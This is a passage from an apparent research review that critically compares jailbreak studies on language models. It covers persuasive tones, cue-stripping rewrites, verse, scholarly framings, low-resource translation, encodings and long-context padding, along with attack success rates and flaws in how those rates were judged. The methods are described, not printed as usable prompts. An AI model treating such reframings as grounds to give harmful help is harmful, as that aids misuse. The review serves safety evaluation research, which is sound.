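| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 48.7% | 9.7% to 12.8% |

The 36.1% figure can't be an average over the eleven tones, because none of their rates exceeds 13.8%. Most likely, the figures for each model count a request as a success if any of its eleven versions succeeds. Every HarmBench percentage for a model is a multiple of 0.5, which fits a denominator of 200 requests rather than 2,200 separate responses. Panda and Rai also interpret the large rises as showing that "at least one linguistic style" gets past a model's safeguards. However, their formula divides the number of unethical responses by the number of prompts, and they don't explain how it counts the eleven versions.

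If this reading is right, the headline result compares the best of eleven tries with a single plain try. Eleven tries raise the success rate a lot even when no tone is especially effective. The average single-tone rate on HarmBench is 7.4%, and if every version of every request had that chance independently, more than half of the requests would succeed at least once. A fairer control would be eleven neutral paraphrases of each request. Sending the plain request eleven times would not be a good control, because at temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same response each time.

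With one try per request, tone has a small effect on HarmBench. A curious tone raised the rate from 10.4% to 13.8%, while most of the other tones lowered it. On JailbreakHub, all eleven tones had far lower rates than the plain requests. These comparisons are shaky because Panda and Rai may have calculated the two sets of figures differently.

The comparison between tones is more reliable, because every tone had the same number of tries. On HarmBench, the curious, fearful and compassionate versions succeeded 12% to 14% of the time, and the angry, threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive versions only 2% to 4%. The order was the same on MultiJail, with smaller gaps, and the tones hardly differed on JailbreakHub. Panda and Rai suggest that models learn to associate gentle or vulnerable phrasing with helpful replies, which is consistent with their HarmBench results.

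Panda and Rai also tried to undo the effect of tone by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the toned requests in a neutral style before the target model received them. On HarmBench, this lowered the average success rate from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the rate for plain requests. They call this causal evidence that tone drives the successes, but their JailbreakHub results cast doubt on that. There, the neutral rewrites succeeded only 5.7% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the original plain requests, so GPT-4.1 must have removed more than the added tone. It may have dropped details or other persuasive framing that the originals already contained.

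Another weakness is that the judge, GPT-4.1, was checked only on responses to the plain HarmBench requests. Two people labelled 400 of these responses and agreed with each other almost perfectly. Compared with their labels, GPT-4.1 missed 6% of cases and wrongly flagged 1.5%. The check did not measure its error rates on responses to a frightened or flattering user, where a model may mix sympathy, warnings and partial help.

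### Removing overt cues

Golchin and Wetter removed cues from requests rather than adding persuasion or changing the tone. They had argued that the standard request sets are full of overt cues, and they tested this by having GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without them. The rewrites replaced alarming words with neutral or descriptive ones and moved the requests to an invented setting, on the grounds that references to real people and institutions can also act as cues. Ten models each responded once to the original version of a request and once to the rewrite.

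| Set | Plain requests, mean ASR | Rewritten requests, mean ASR | Range across ten models after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (207 requests) | 3.86% | 87.54% | 79.71% to 95.65% |
| HarmBench (200 requests) | 10.55% | 79.10% | 70.50% to 89.00% |
| StrongREJECT (288 requests) | 3.54% | 88.06% | 73.96% to 96.53% |

These are the largest increases in any one-try comparison described here, and every model showed them. GPT-4o gave harmful help with none of the plain AdvBench requests but with 81% of the rewritten ones. Golchin and Wetter then ran further rounds in which GPT-5.1 revised the rewrites that had failed. The rates rose to between 90% and 100%, but these figures count several attempts per request, so they are not comparable with the rates for the plain requests.

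Such high rates could overstate the harm obtained, because a detailed answer about an invented world may be useless in the real one. Golchin and Wetter designed their scoring to account for this. For every base request, GPT-4o first wrote a criterion describing the original harmful aim. GPT-5.1 then rated each response twice against that criterion, once for how unsafe it was and once for how practical its details would be in the real world after reasonable adjustments. A response counted as a success only if it scored at least 3 out of 5 on both ratings. Under the instructions, a response that no longer served the original aim should have received a safer rating.

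On average, at least 98% of the unsafe responses also passed the practicality test. To check the judge's ratings, Golchin and Wetter had three experts rate 100 randomly chosen responses. The experts' majority rating matched the judge's on safety for 90 responses and on practicality for 94.

The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because if almost every response in the sample was practical, a judge that always answered "practical" could score about as well. Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that one category dominated, and for that reason they report plain agreement without correcting for chance. The experts also agreed with each other on practicality only 77% of the time, compared with 82% on safety. They evidently differ on whether advice about an invented setting carries over to a real one.

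The exact percentages are uncertain, but errors of this size can't explain the main finding that these rewrites greatly increase harmful help. Even if all ten disagreements on safety were false successes, the AdvBench rate would fall only from about 88% to about 78%, still some twenty times the rate for plain requests.

The cause of the increase is less clear. Golchin and Wetter conclude that overt cues largely drive refusals, but the rewrites in their main experiment always changed the vocabulary and the setting together. An invented setting can make refusal less likely even if the alarming words stay, because a model trained to help with games and fiction may treat the request as creative work. Golchin and Wetter also turned the models' reasoning off or set it low where they could. A model that reasoned about the request first might have recognized its aim more often.

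### Verse

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* compared harmful requests in prose with the same requests in verse. DeepSeek-R1 turned the 1,200 baseline prompts from AILuminate into poems, under instructions to keep the original task and not strengthen the harmful content. The researchers sent each prose prompt and each poem once to 25 models from nine companies, and three language models judged the responses by majority vote. The mean attack success rate was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for poems.

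The increase appears in all twelve risk categories, from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy, so it doesn't come from one badly protected topic. It varies far more between companies than between categories. DeepSeek's models went from 9.9% to 72.0% and Google's from 8.9% to 65.8%, while OpenAI's went from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%.

The word "universal" in the title is too strong. GPT-5 Nano's rate rose from 0.82% to 1.47%, which could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, a larger change than chance would usually produce with 1,200 prompts. Either some training already keeps models refusing when a request is written in verse, or these models don't understand the poems well enough to answer them.

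The researchers favor something like the second explanation. They report that smaller models consistently refuse more often than larger ones from the same company, and suggest that the smaller models may fail to decode the metaphors, which would fit mismatched generalization. The pattern holds in the GPT-5 family, where the requests succeeded 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest. But other families in the same results contradict it. The requests succeeded 23.3% of the time with the smaller of OpenAI's two open models and 8.9% with the larger, and more often with Qwen3-32B than with Qwen3-Max. Google's three Gemini 2.5 models had rates within two percentage points of one another.

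The study also includes 20 poems that the researchers wrote themselves, in English and Italian. Their mean success rate was 62%, and rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The study did not report results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse. The requests covered topics such as cyberattacks and weapons, and some models might have answered a few of them in plain wording. With only 20 poems, a single response also changes a model's rate by five points.

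Part of the measured increase may come from the scoring. The judge models were told to mark a response unsafe if it gave practical instructions, but also if it showed any "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". A model that goes along with a poem's request in vague, figurative language could meet that definition without giving usable help, and such replies are more likely after a poem than after a blunt question. The researchers had five annotators label 600 of the responses and report strong agreement with the judges, but give no separate error rates for prose and verse. The three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the poems.

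The researchers compare their 35-point increase with the increase of about 20 points that MLCommons measured for established jailbreaks on the same kind of prompts. They take this as a sign that verse does at least as well as specialized techniques. But the plain prompts succeeded 20% of the time in the MLCommons results and 8% of the time in theirs. The two scoring systems clearly differ, so the increases can't be used to rank verse against the other techniques.

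Turning a request into verse changes its words, but it also adds metaphor, an unfamiliar layout and greater length. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of figurative language, meter, unusual vocabulary and narrative. They also used one set of instructions and one model to produce all 1,200 poems, and other poems might give different rates.

### Literary and scholarly tasks

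*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, again started from AILuminate prompts, but placed each harmful aim inside a text in one of five styles, such as a theological debate or a stream of consciousness, and asked the model to interpret, translate or analyze it. The user therefore sets a scholarly exercise whose answer contains the harmful content, instead of asking for that content as in the poems.

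The benchmark has 7,047 items, and results cover 31 models. Plain prompts succeeded 3.84% of the time. Success rates for the transformed prompts ranged from 36.8% for the stream of consciousness to about 65% for the theological debate. Anthropic had the lowest company average, at 16.7%, followed by MiniMax at 29.2%. OpenAI and Qwen averaged near 42%, and several other companies averaged above 65%. Rates for individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

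The paper gives the combined rate for the transformed prompts as 55.14% in one place and 55.75% in the summary, so the gap from the plain prompts is either 51.3 or 51.9 points. It also lists GPT-5.4 Nano among the tested models, but the results have MiniMax M2.7 in its place. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimals.

Five models appear in both this benchmark and the poetry study, so their results give a rough idea of how much changing the task adds. The plain rates below come from the poetry study.

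| Model | Plain prose | Verse | Literary and scholarly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B mostly refused harmful requests written in verse but not those presented as scholarly tasks, so their weakness can't simply be an inability to handle literary language. A likely reason is competing objectives, since Galisai and colleagues designed the tasks so that completing the analysis would conflict with refusing. The benchmark is useful for finding a model's weak points, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

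The two studies also scored responses differently, which could account for some of the gap. The judges in the humanities benchmark saw only the model's response and had to classify uncertain cases as unsafe. Without the prompt, an essay on a fictional conspiracy might look suspicious even if it wouldn't really help anyone do harm.

A model's overall rate of unsafe responses can hide large differences between topics. Claude Opus 4.6 had an overall rate of 15.6%. It gave no unsafe responses to the transformed prompts about weapons capable of mass harm, but 34.8% of its responses on financial advice counted as unsafe. Most models were less safe on weapons. Across all models, the transformed prompts succeeded 57% of the time on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, slightly more often than in the other risk groups.

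### Whether a rewrite keeps the original aim

A comparison between plain and reworded requests assumes that both ask for the same thing. If some rewrites lose the original aim, the measured rate combines two kinds of prompt. Let $q$ be the share of rewrites that keep the aim, $a$ the success rate on those, and $b$ the share of responses to the other rewrites that the judge counts as successes. The measured rate is

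$$\mathrm{ASR}=q\,a+(1-q)\,b$$

Suppose that 80% of the rewrites keep the original aim and the model gives harmful help with 40% of those. If the judge rejects every response to the other rewrites, the measured rate is 32%, which is too low. If the judge accepts 60% of those responses, the measured rate is 44%, which is too high. Rewrites that lose the original aim can therefore lower or raise the measured rate, depending mostly on what the judge compares the response with.

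The persuasion experiments largely avoid the difficulty because the persuasive prompt and its control contain the same question about the same substance. Golchin and Wetter's judge compared each response with a description of the original aim, which should keep $b$ low. Rewrites that drifted from that aim would then have lowered their success rates, so drift is unlikely to have caused the rise to 88%. The judges in the humanities benchmark were not shown the original aim, so they could detect harmful content but couldn't tell whether it matched the base request.

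For the poems, the researchers checked whether each rewrite still belonged to its original risk category and discarded fewer than 1%. This test is loose because a request for a specific criminal method and a request for a general description of the same crime belong to the same category, though only the first may deserve a refusal. Rewriting a request as verse is likely to make it less specific, since metaphor tends to replace exact terms with suggestive ones. A model that answers the vaguer request would then appear less safe than it is.

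Researchers could check more directly by showing people only the rewritten request, having them state what it asks for, and comparing their statements with the base request. This would give an estimate of $q$ and identify rewrites whose purpose a careful reader can't recover. Researchers could also put harmless requests through the same transformation and count how many of the responses the judge marks as unsafe. Without that control, a judge that flags all theological debates about forbidden knowledge will produce a high success rate whatever the model does.

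### How much wording alone explains

The measured effect increases roughly with the number of things the rewording changes. Subtle persuasion added 16 points on borderline requests, verse added 35 on a standard set, and the scholarly tasks added about 51. Cue removal, which changed both vocabulary and setting, had the largest effect, at 69 to 85 points. The experiments used different models, requests and judges, so the differences between these numbers don't measure the contribution of any single change.

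The persuasion experiments give the clearest estimate of the effect of wording, because the request stays the same and both versions get the same number of tries. They show that a few words around a request can change a model's decision, sometimes completely. The requests involved regulated drugs and mild insults, which models are often willing to discuss anyway. There is less evidence about wording alone for requests that models almost always refuse. Sorokoletova and colleagues swapped words between poems and prose, and their results suggest that vocabulary is one cause, but they tested only 30 pairs of prompts and one model.

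A larger experiment could settle how much the vocabulary and the setting each contribute. It would need four versions of every request, with and without overt cues, in a real and an invented setting. The success rates in this example are invented:

| | Real setting | Invented setting |
|---|---|---|
| With overt cues | 5% | 30% |
| Without overt cues | 40% | 85% |

Here removing the cues alone adds 35 points and the invented setting alone adds 25. Together they add 80, which is 20 more than the sum, so each change makes the other more effective. Golchin and Wetter's comparison corresponds to the top left and bottom right cells. With only those two cells, the 80 points could come almost entirely from removing the cues, almost entirely from the setting, or from the combination. The version without cues in a real setting matters most for the question of wording because it is closest to how a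 person with a harmful aim might write.

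## Experiments that disguise the text of a request

A model has to work out what a disguised request says before it can refuse or answer, whereas a reworded request is still ordinary readable text. Researchers have tested three broad kinds of disguise: translation into languages that are rare in training data, encodings that represent the text in another form, and noise such as misspellings or altered characters. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) includes all three among its 20 variations and converts encoded responses back into plain text before judging them.

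A model that misreads a disguised request may produce nonsense or answer a different question, which is neither a refusal nor harmful help. The measured effect of a disguise therefore depends heavily on whether a study counts every response that isn't a refusal or only those that help with the harmful request.

### Early results with rare languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the responses back into English. They reported a success rate of 79% for four low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, compared with 1% for the English originals.

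The 79% counts a request as a success if it worked in any of the four languages, with one try in each. Individually, the languages worked between 16% and 53% of the time, or 35% on average. But the extra tries can't explain the whole gap, because four widely used languages combined in the same way reached only 11%.

People labelled each response as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. In one of the rare languages, GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests but engaged with only 29%. The other two-thirds of its responses were unclear, so a judge that checked only for refusals would have reported a success rate above 95%. In some unclear responses, GPT-4 repeated phrases or just identified the language. In others, it misunderstood a word, for example taking a "script" for hacking to be a theatre script. The 29% may still overstate harm, because a response only had to engage with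 the topic to count.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for Scots Gaelic, but the responses they got were generally vacuous or incoherent. The earlier paper had printed the beginning of a response that appeared to give bomb-making instructions, but the full responses that Souly and colleagues obtained contained no usable information about explosives.

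### Three success rates for the same translated requests

The three judges in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* disagreed most about translated requests. The researchers translated their 50 AdvBench requests into the same four rare languages and sent them to their three small models, giving 150 combinations of request and model. They then translated the responses into English for scoring. The rates for plain requests below are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

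| Judge | Plain requests, one response | Translated requests, best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 12.7% | 96.0% (144 of 150) |
| Classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% (94 of 150) |
| Qwen3-30B with rubric | 8.0% | 2.7% (4 of 150) |

Translation succeeds against these models almost every time when judged by the keyword list, but when judged by the rubric, it produces harmful help less often than asking plainly, even with four tries instead of one. That apparent decrease is weak evidence that translation makes a model safer, because it is a drop from only 12 successes to 4, and nearly all of them came from Vicuna. The gap of 93 percentage points between the two judges is far too large to dismiss in the same way.

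The researchers also read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier had scored. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, probably because it treated the prompt as a translation task. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 responses as successes, so at least 21 of those successes were just translated requests. The classifier may have reacted to the harmful words in the translated requests.

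At most 19 of these 50 responses (38%) could have given harmful help, which supports the rubric's low figure over the other two. The exact figure of 2.7% is less certain, because nobody had checked how accurately Qwen3-30B judges translated responses, and machine translation may have made some useful answers look vague. The three models are also small, and larger ones may understand rare languages better.

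Translation can mislead automated checks in other ways. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual safety classifier, reports that an English keyword check missed a refusal written in Swahili. In a jailbreak study, the same mistake would count a refusal as a successful jailbreak. The paper also used a language model to check whether its translations kept the original harmful intent, but turned this check off for some African languages because even leading models could not do it reliably. A low jailbreak success rate in such a language may therefore come from a bad translation that no longer asks for anything harmful.

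### How disguise affects the quality of answers

Souly and colleagues suspected that many jailbreaks make a model more willing to answer but less able to answer well. When an aligned model gets a harmful request, a poor result could come from either unwillingness or inability, so they ran two experiments in which willingness should not vary.

Souly and colleagues ran two experiments to test how jailbreaks affect the quality of a model's answers. In one, they applied 37 jailbreak methods to the StrongREJECT requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests. In the other, they applied the methods to 171 harmless exam questions and sent them to GPT-4o. In both, the methods that most reduced refusals in aligned models tended to produce the worst answers. This helps explain why it is so misleading to score jailbreaks by checking answers against a list of refusal keywords.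 When Souly and colleagues ranked methods by their success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the keyword ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so methods that ranked higher by keywords tended to rank lower with human graders.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss of quality with questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, used jailbreaks to get around the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct. They defined the jailbreak tax as

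$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}$$

where $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy on the plain questions and $A_1$ is its accuracy on the questions that it answers under the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the tax is one third. Refusals don't count towards $A_1$, so the tax measures the quality of the answers separately from how often the model gives one.

The largest loss of accuracy was 92%, on maths questions. Translation reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by more than 40% on the hardest maths problems. Simply telling the model to disregard the instruction to refuse caused no loss, which indicates that the losses came from the jailbreaks and not from teaching the model to refuse. There was no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy.

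In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test at Anthropic with newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which encode the text, to five sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning set to the maximum, lost only 7.7%. In an audit of three Claude models, accuracy correlated strongly with success at decoding the text ($r=0.79$), and the strongest of the three could read several encodings that Haiku could not.

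Nikolić and colleagues found no such advantage for larger models. The tax was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B and 70B versions. The studies may disagree because they used different mixes of jailbreaks. Most of Zhu and colleagues' methods disguise text that a more capable model can recover. Nikolić and colleagues' largest losses came from methods in which another model rewrites the prompt, and even a more capable model can't recover details lost in the rewriting.

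The small loss for Opus 4.6 may not extend to longer tasks. Choosing among four or five answers is easier than writing a long set of correct instructions, and the loss was nearly twice as large on the questions that needed the most reasoning as on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test on a many-step task, the average loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training under some of the same jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable, partly because the strongest method they tested caused a loss of only 2% for Opus 4.6.

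### Separating willingness from ability

If stronger models are better at reading disguised text, they may give more harmful help without being any more willing to do so. In this invented example, two models refuse half of the disguised requests they understand and answer the other half:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the request | 20% | 90% |
| Refuses | 10% | 45% |
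| Gives harmful help | 10% | 45% |
| Gives a confused reply | 80% | 10% |

The attack success rate is more than four times as high for the stronger model, although both models make the same choice whenever they understand the disguised request. The refusal rate alone is also misleading, because it makes the stronger model look safer.

A researcher can separate the two causes by putting harmless questions of similar difficulty into the same disguise. Models have no reason to refuse these, so the share they answer correctly estimates how often they can read and answer disguised text. Dividing the rate of harmful help by this share estimates willingness. In the example, that is 10/20 for the weaker model and 45/90 for the stronger one, or 50% for both. The estimate is less reliable if the harmless questions are poorly matched to the harmful ones. A model may, for instance, be able to answer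 a short factual question in a disguise that prevents it from giving detailed instructions.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models in seven languages with related controls. Each harmful request came with a link to a web page that contained harmful help. A model first decided whether to open the page and then wrote its answer. On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of those in other languages. A greater tendency to open links does not fully explain this difference. In one lower-resource language, four commercial models opened the page for about 95% of harmless requests, the same as in English, but for 73.3% of harmful requests, compared with 39.1% in English.

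Once the models had opened the page, using four lower-resource languages raised the share of harmful answers from 46.5% to 60.7% for the commercial models, but lowered it from 64.3% to 52.7% for four small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

The small models had not become more cautious in the lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25% of their answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. When Nawal and colleagues tested comprehension, the models correctly summarized the aim of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in each lower-resource language. On requests the models understood, apart from those about copying protected text, the share of harmful answers hardly changed. The exact shares are uncertain because an automated judge sorted the answers into refusals and failures, and no native speakers checked the harm labels in the lower-resource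 languages.

### Whether disguise still lowers refusal

In some small open models, translation still has a large effect. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they could still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper did not measure whether the answers were useful, so the 56.1% of harmful requests that the models did not refuse in these languages should not be read as an attack success rate.

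They did examine why the refusals disappeared. They used the models' activations in high-resource languages to compute a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It also separated the two in low-resource languages, but harmful requests scored lower on it. Adding more of the direction to the activations restored many refusals. This is causal evidence that the models' internal signal of harm is often too weak to trigger a refusal, as mismatched generalization would predict.

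In such studies, a model's poor grasp of a rare language could still be a cause. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) avoids part of this problem by changing how a request is written but not its language. It presents the same 200 AdvBench requests to ten open models in six written forms, with matched harmless requests in every form. One comparison uses two scripts for the same language with a fixed conversion between them, so text in the second script contains all the information in the first. Another stays in English and changes only some of the characters. The paper attributes the resulting jailbreaks to models failing to act on meaning they can recover.

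Translating a single harmful question now seems much less likely to get a harmful response from commercial models than it was in 2023. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 harmful prompts in English and four African languages to seven models from 2024 and 2025. Only one model gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%. They contrast this with the 83% that other researchers measured for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in 2023.

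Language clearly affected whether replies were harmful, harmless or unrelated to the question. When Marx and Dunaiski combined the harmless and unrelated replies, the effect of language on the rate of harmful replies was not statistically significant ($p=0.089$). However, the test used so few prompts that it could have missed a moderate effect, and English had the lowest rate of harmful replies for every model.

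In longer conversations, replacing machine translation with native speakers raised the average success rate from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, but it can't be the only reason for the improvement. The native speakers also adapted their messages to the model's replies, and success rose by 15 percentage points even in English, where there was nothing to translate.

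Recent models differ in how much their refusals depend on which part of a request is in another language. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated either the instruction or the harmful content of 190 harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. Both languages are widely used, so poor comprehension is a less likely explanation for any difference. Switching which part was translated changed GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate by less than 2 percentage points, but in Spanish it changed Mistral Small 4's by 13.7 points. This comparison does not measure how much translation lowers refusal overall.

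There is less evidence on spelling and character noise alone. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, report that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted attacks that disguise the literal text much better than other attacks. The severity-weighted success rate was 13% for attacks that disguise the text, compared with 52.7% overall.

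## Experiments that add length to the prompt

Other experiments keep the request in plain, readable words and lengthen the prompt around it with padding, or filler, which is text that doesn't change the request. Some models refuse less often in long prompts, others refuse more often, and a single model can do both at different lengths. Many of the experiments also changed something besides length, and in some the models became unable to do even harmless tasks.

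### Harmful, harmless and meaningless filler

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (about 96,000 words), close to the most that the models accept. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with its filters switched off. Some prompts were many-shot, with either harmful or harmless examples, and others contained essays or meaningless placeholder text. The request always came last, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

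Kim and colleagues conclude that length matters more than content. Their best evidence comes from prompts that filled 128,000 tokens with different numbers of harmful examples. Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of 92% with 128 long examples, 87% with 512 medium ones and 64% with 2,048 short ones. At half the length, its rate was never above 22%. Llama-3.1-70B had rates of 80% to 88% at full length and at most 31% at half. For both models, attacks with 128 examples at full length succeeded far more often than attacks with 1,024 at half the length, so the number of examples can't explain the difference. However, the full-length prompts were just below the longest input that the models accept, so the cause may be closeness to that limit and not length in general.

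Their results for other kinds of filler fit the conclusion less well. The table gives the ASR of six models without filler and with about 128,000 tokens of each kind.

| Model | No filler | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Essays | Placeholder text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 14% | 4% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 4% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
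| Llama-3.2-3B | 6% | 0% | 2% | 9% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3% | 85% | 33% | 15% | 95% |

The kind of filler can affect how often a model gives harmful help, even when the length is the same. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful help with 15% of requests after essays and 95% after the same amount of placeholder text. Only this model and Qwen2.5-7B had much higher rates at full length than without filler. Qwen2.5-14B had a lower rate with all four kinds of filler, and the other three models' rates changed little.

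The rates also did not rise steadily as the prompts grew. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-70B's rate rose from 3% to 91% at about 8,000 tokens, then fell to 15% at 128,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 16% to a peak of 49% with the same filler, then fell to 0.6%. A single harmless question and answer, about 245 tokens long, raised Llama-3.1-70B's rate from 3% to 83%, while 256 of them lowered it to zero. Diluted attention is unlikely to explain the rise to 83%, because 245 tokens is probably too little text to draw the model's attention away from the request.

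In the Llama models, harmless examples often worked at least as well as harmful ones. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful content isn't necessary, but content may still matter. Llama 3.1's developers had trained it to resist many-shot attacks, so a long run of harmful examples may itself make the model refuse. A test of Llama-3.1-8B supports this explanation: before post-training, the model followed harmful examples more readily than harmless ones, while the aligned version did the reverse.

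The results for Llama-3.1-8B also show a limit of the 2024 power law, which describes how the probability of a harmful response grows with the number of examples. That probability kept rising as Kim and colleagues added examples, but the ASR stayed close to zero at most lengths, which is possible because a very unlikely response can become many times more likely and still almost never appear.

### How the choice of requests affects the result

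To choose their test requests, Kim and colleagues sent candidates without filler to models including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, dropped any that the models answered, and kept 50. This is a reasonable way to remove requests that are not really harmful, but it also makes the starting ASR low. With an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, the six models in the table started at 0% to 2%, so filler could raise the rate but hardly lower it.

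An invented example shows how this kind of selection can create an apparent effect. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in a short prompt and answers the other 20. In a long prompt, it answers 10 that it used to refuse and refuses 10 that it used to answer, so its refusal rate is still 80%. A researcher who kept only the 80 requests refused in the short prompt would see the rate fall from 100% to 87.5% and might conclude that length weakens refusal. Refusal can rise or fall on requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, like those in the 2026 persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues.

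Most of the runs by Kim and colleagues, including all those in the table, also opened with a role-play instruction that pressed the model to comply. With this instruction and no filler, the rates ranged from 2% to 36%, so some had room to fall when filler was added, and several did. The instruction came at the start of the prompt and the request at the end, so adding filler moved them further apart. The rates could therefore have fallen at middle lengths because the instruction lost influence.

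Kim and colleagues tested the ordinary instruction only with harmful examples as filler. At 128,000 tokens, the attack success rate rose to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B, 78% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22% for Qwen2.5-14B, while the other three models stayed below 5%. This is good evidence that a very long many-shot prompt can stop some models from refusing. All the evidence that harmless or meaningless text can do the same comes from prompts that also pressed the model to comply.

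The judge, GPT-4o, may also have inflated the rates. It labelled 96% of a sample of 500 responses correctly, but it was told that a model which agrees to a request has probably given a harmful response. A model near its input limit might agree and then write something useless. Kim and colleagues did not test the models on harmless tasks at the same prompt lengths, so their results can't show how often this happened.

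### Padding in tasks for AI agents

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, did include harmless tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, the benchmark of harmful jobs that require software tools. They used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, to keep planning mistakes from hiding the effect of length. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia and textbook passages related to the task's topic, or descriptions of other tasks. It came before or after the real task.

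The table shows what happened as they added random tokens after the task.

| Model | Stated input limit | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
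| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

Grok's refusal rate clearly fell, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens of padding, while the results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it near 40%.

The same padding moved the refusal rates of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok in opposite directions, so length doesn't affect all models the same way. Their starting points may explain part of the contrast, because a refusal rate of 5% can hardly fall and one of 80% has much more room to fall than to rise. If long prompts simply made a model's decisions more erratic, both rates would move towards the middle. GPT-5 doesn't fit this pattern, since its refusal rate started high and stayed high.

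A drop in refusals is dangerous only if the model can still do the task. Grok completed none of the harmless tasks with 200,000 tokens of padding, so at that length its lower refusal rate probably did not lead to more harm. It lost most of its ability between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, a small fraction of its stated limit of 2 million.

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level. Lost ability accounts for much of this, because its score on harmless tasks halved. More frequent refusals can explain the remaining drop of about a third, because the share of harmful tasks that the model did not refuse fell by a similar proportion, from 95% to 60%. The calculation is rough, because refusing harmless tasks also lowers the harmless score. With 800,000 tokens, the model refused less often than with 200,000, but its ability continued to fall, so refusals don't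 always rise as ability falls.

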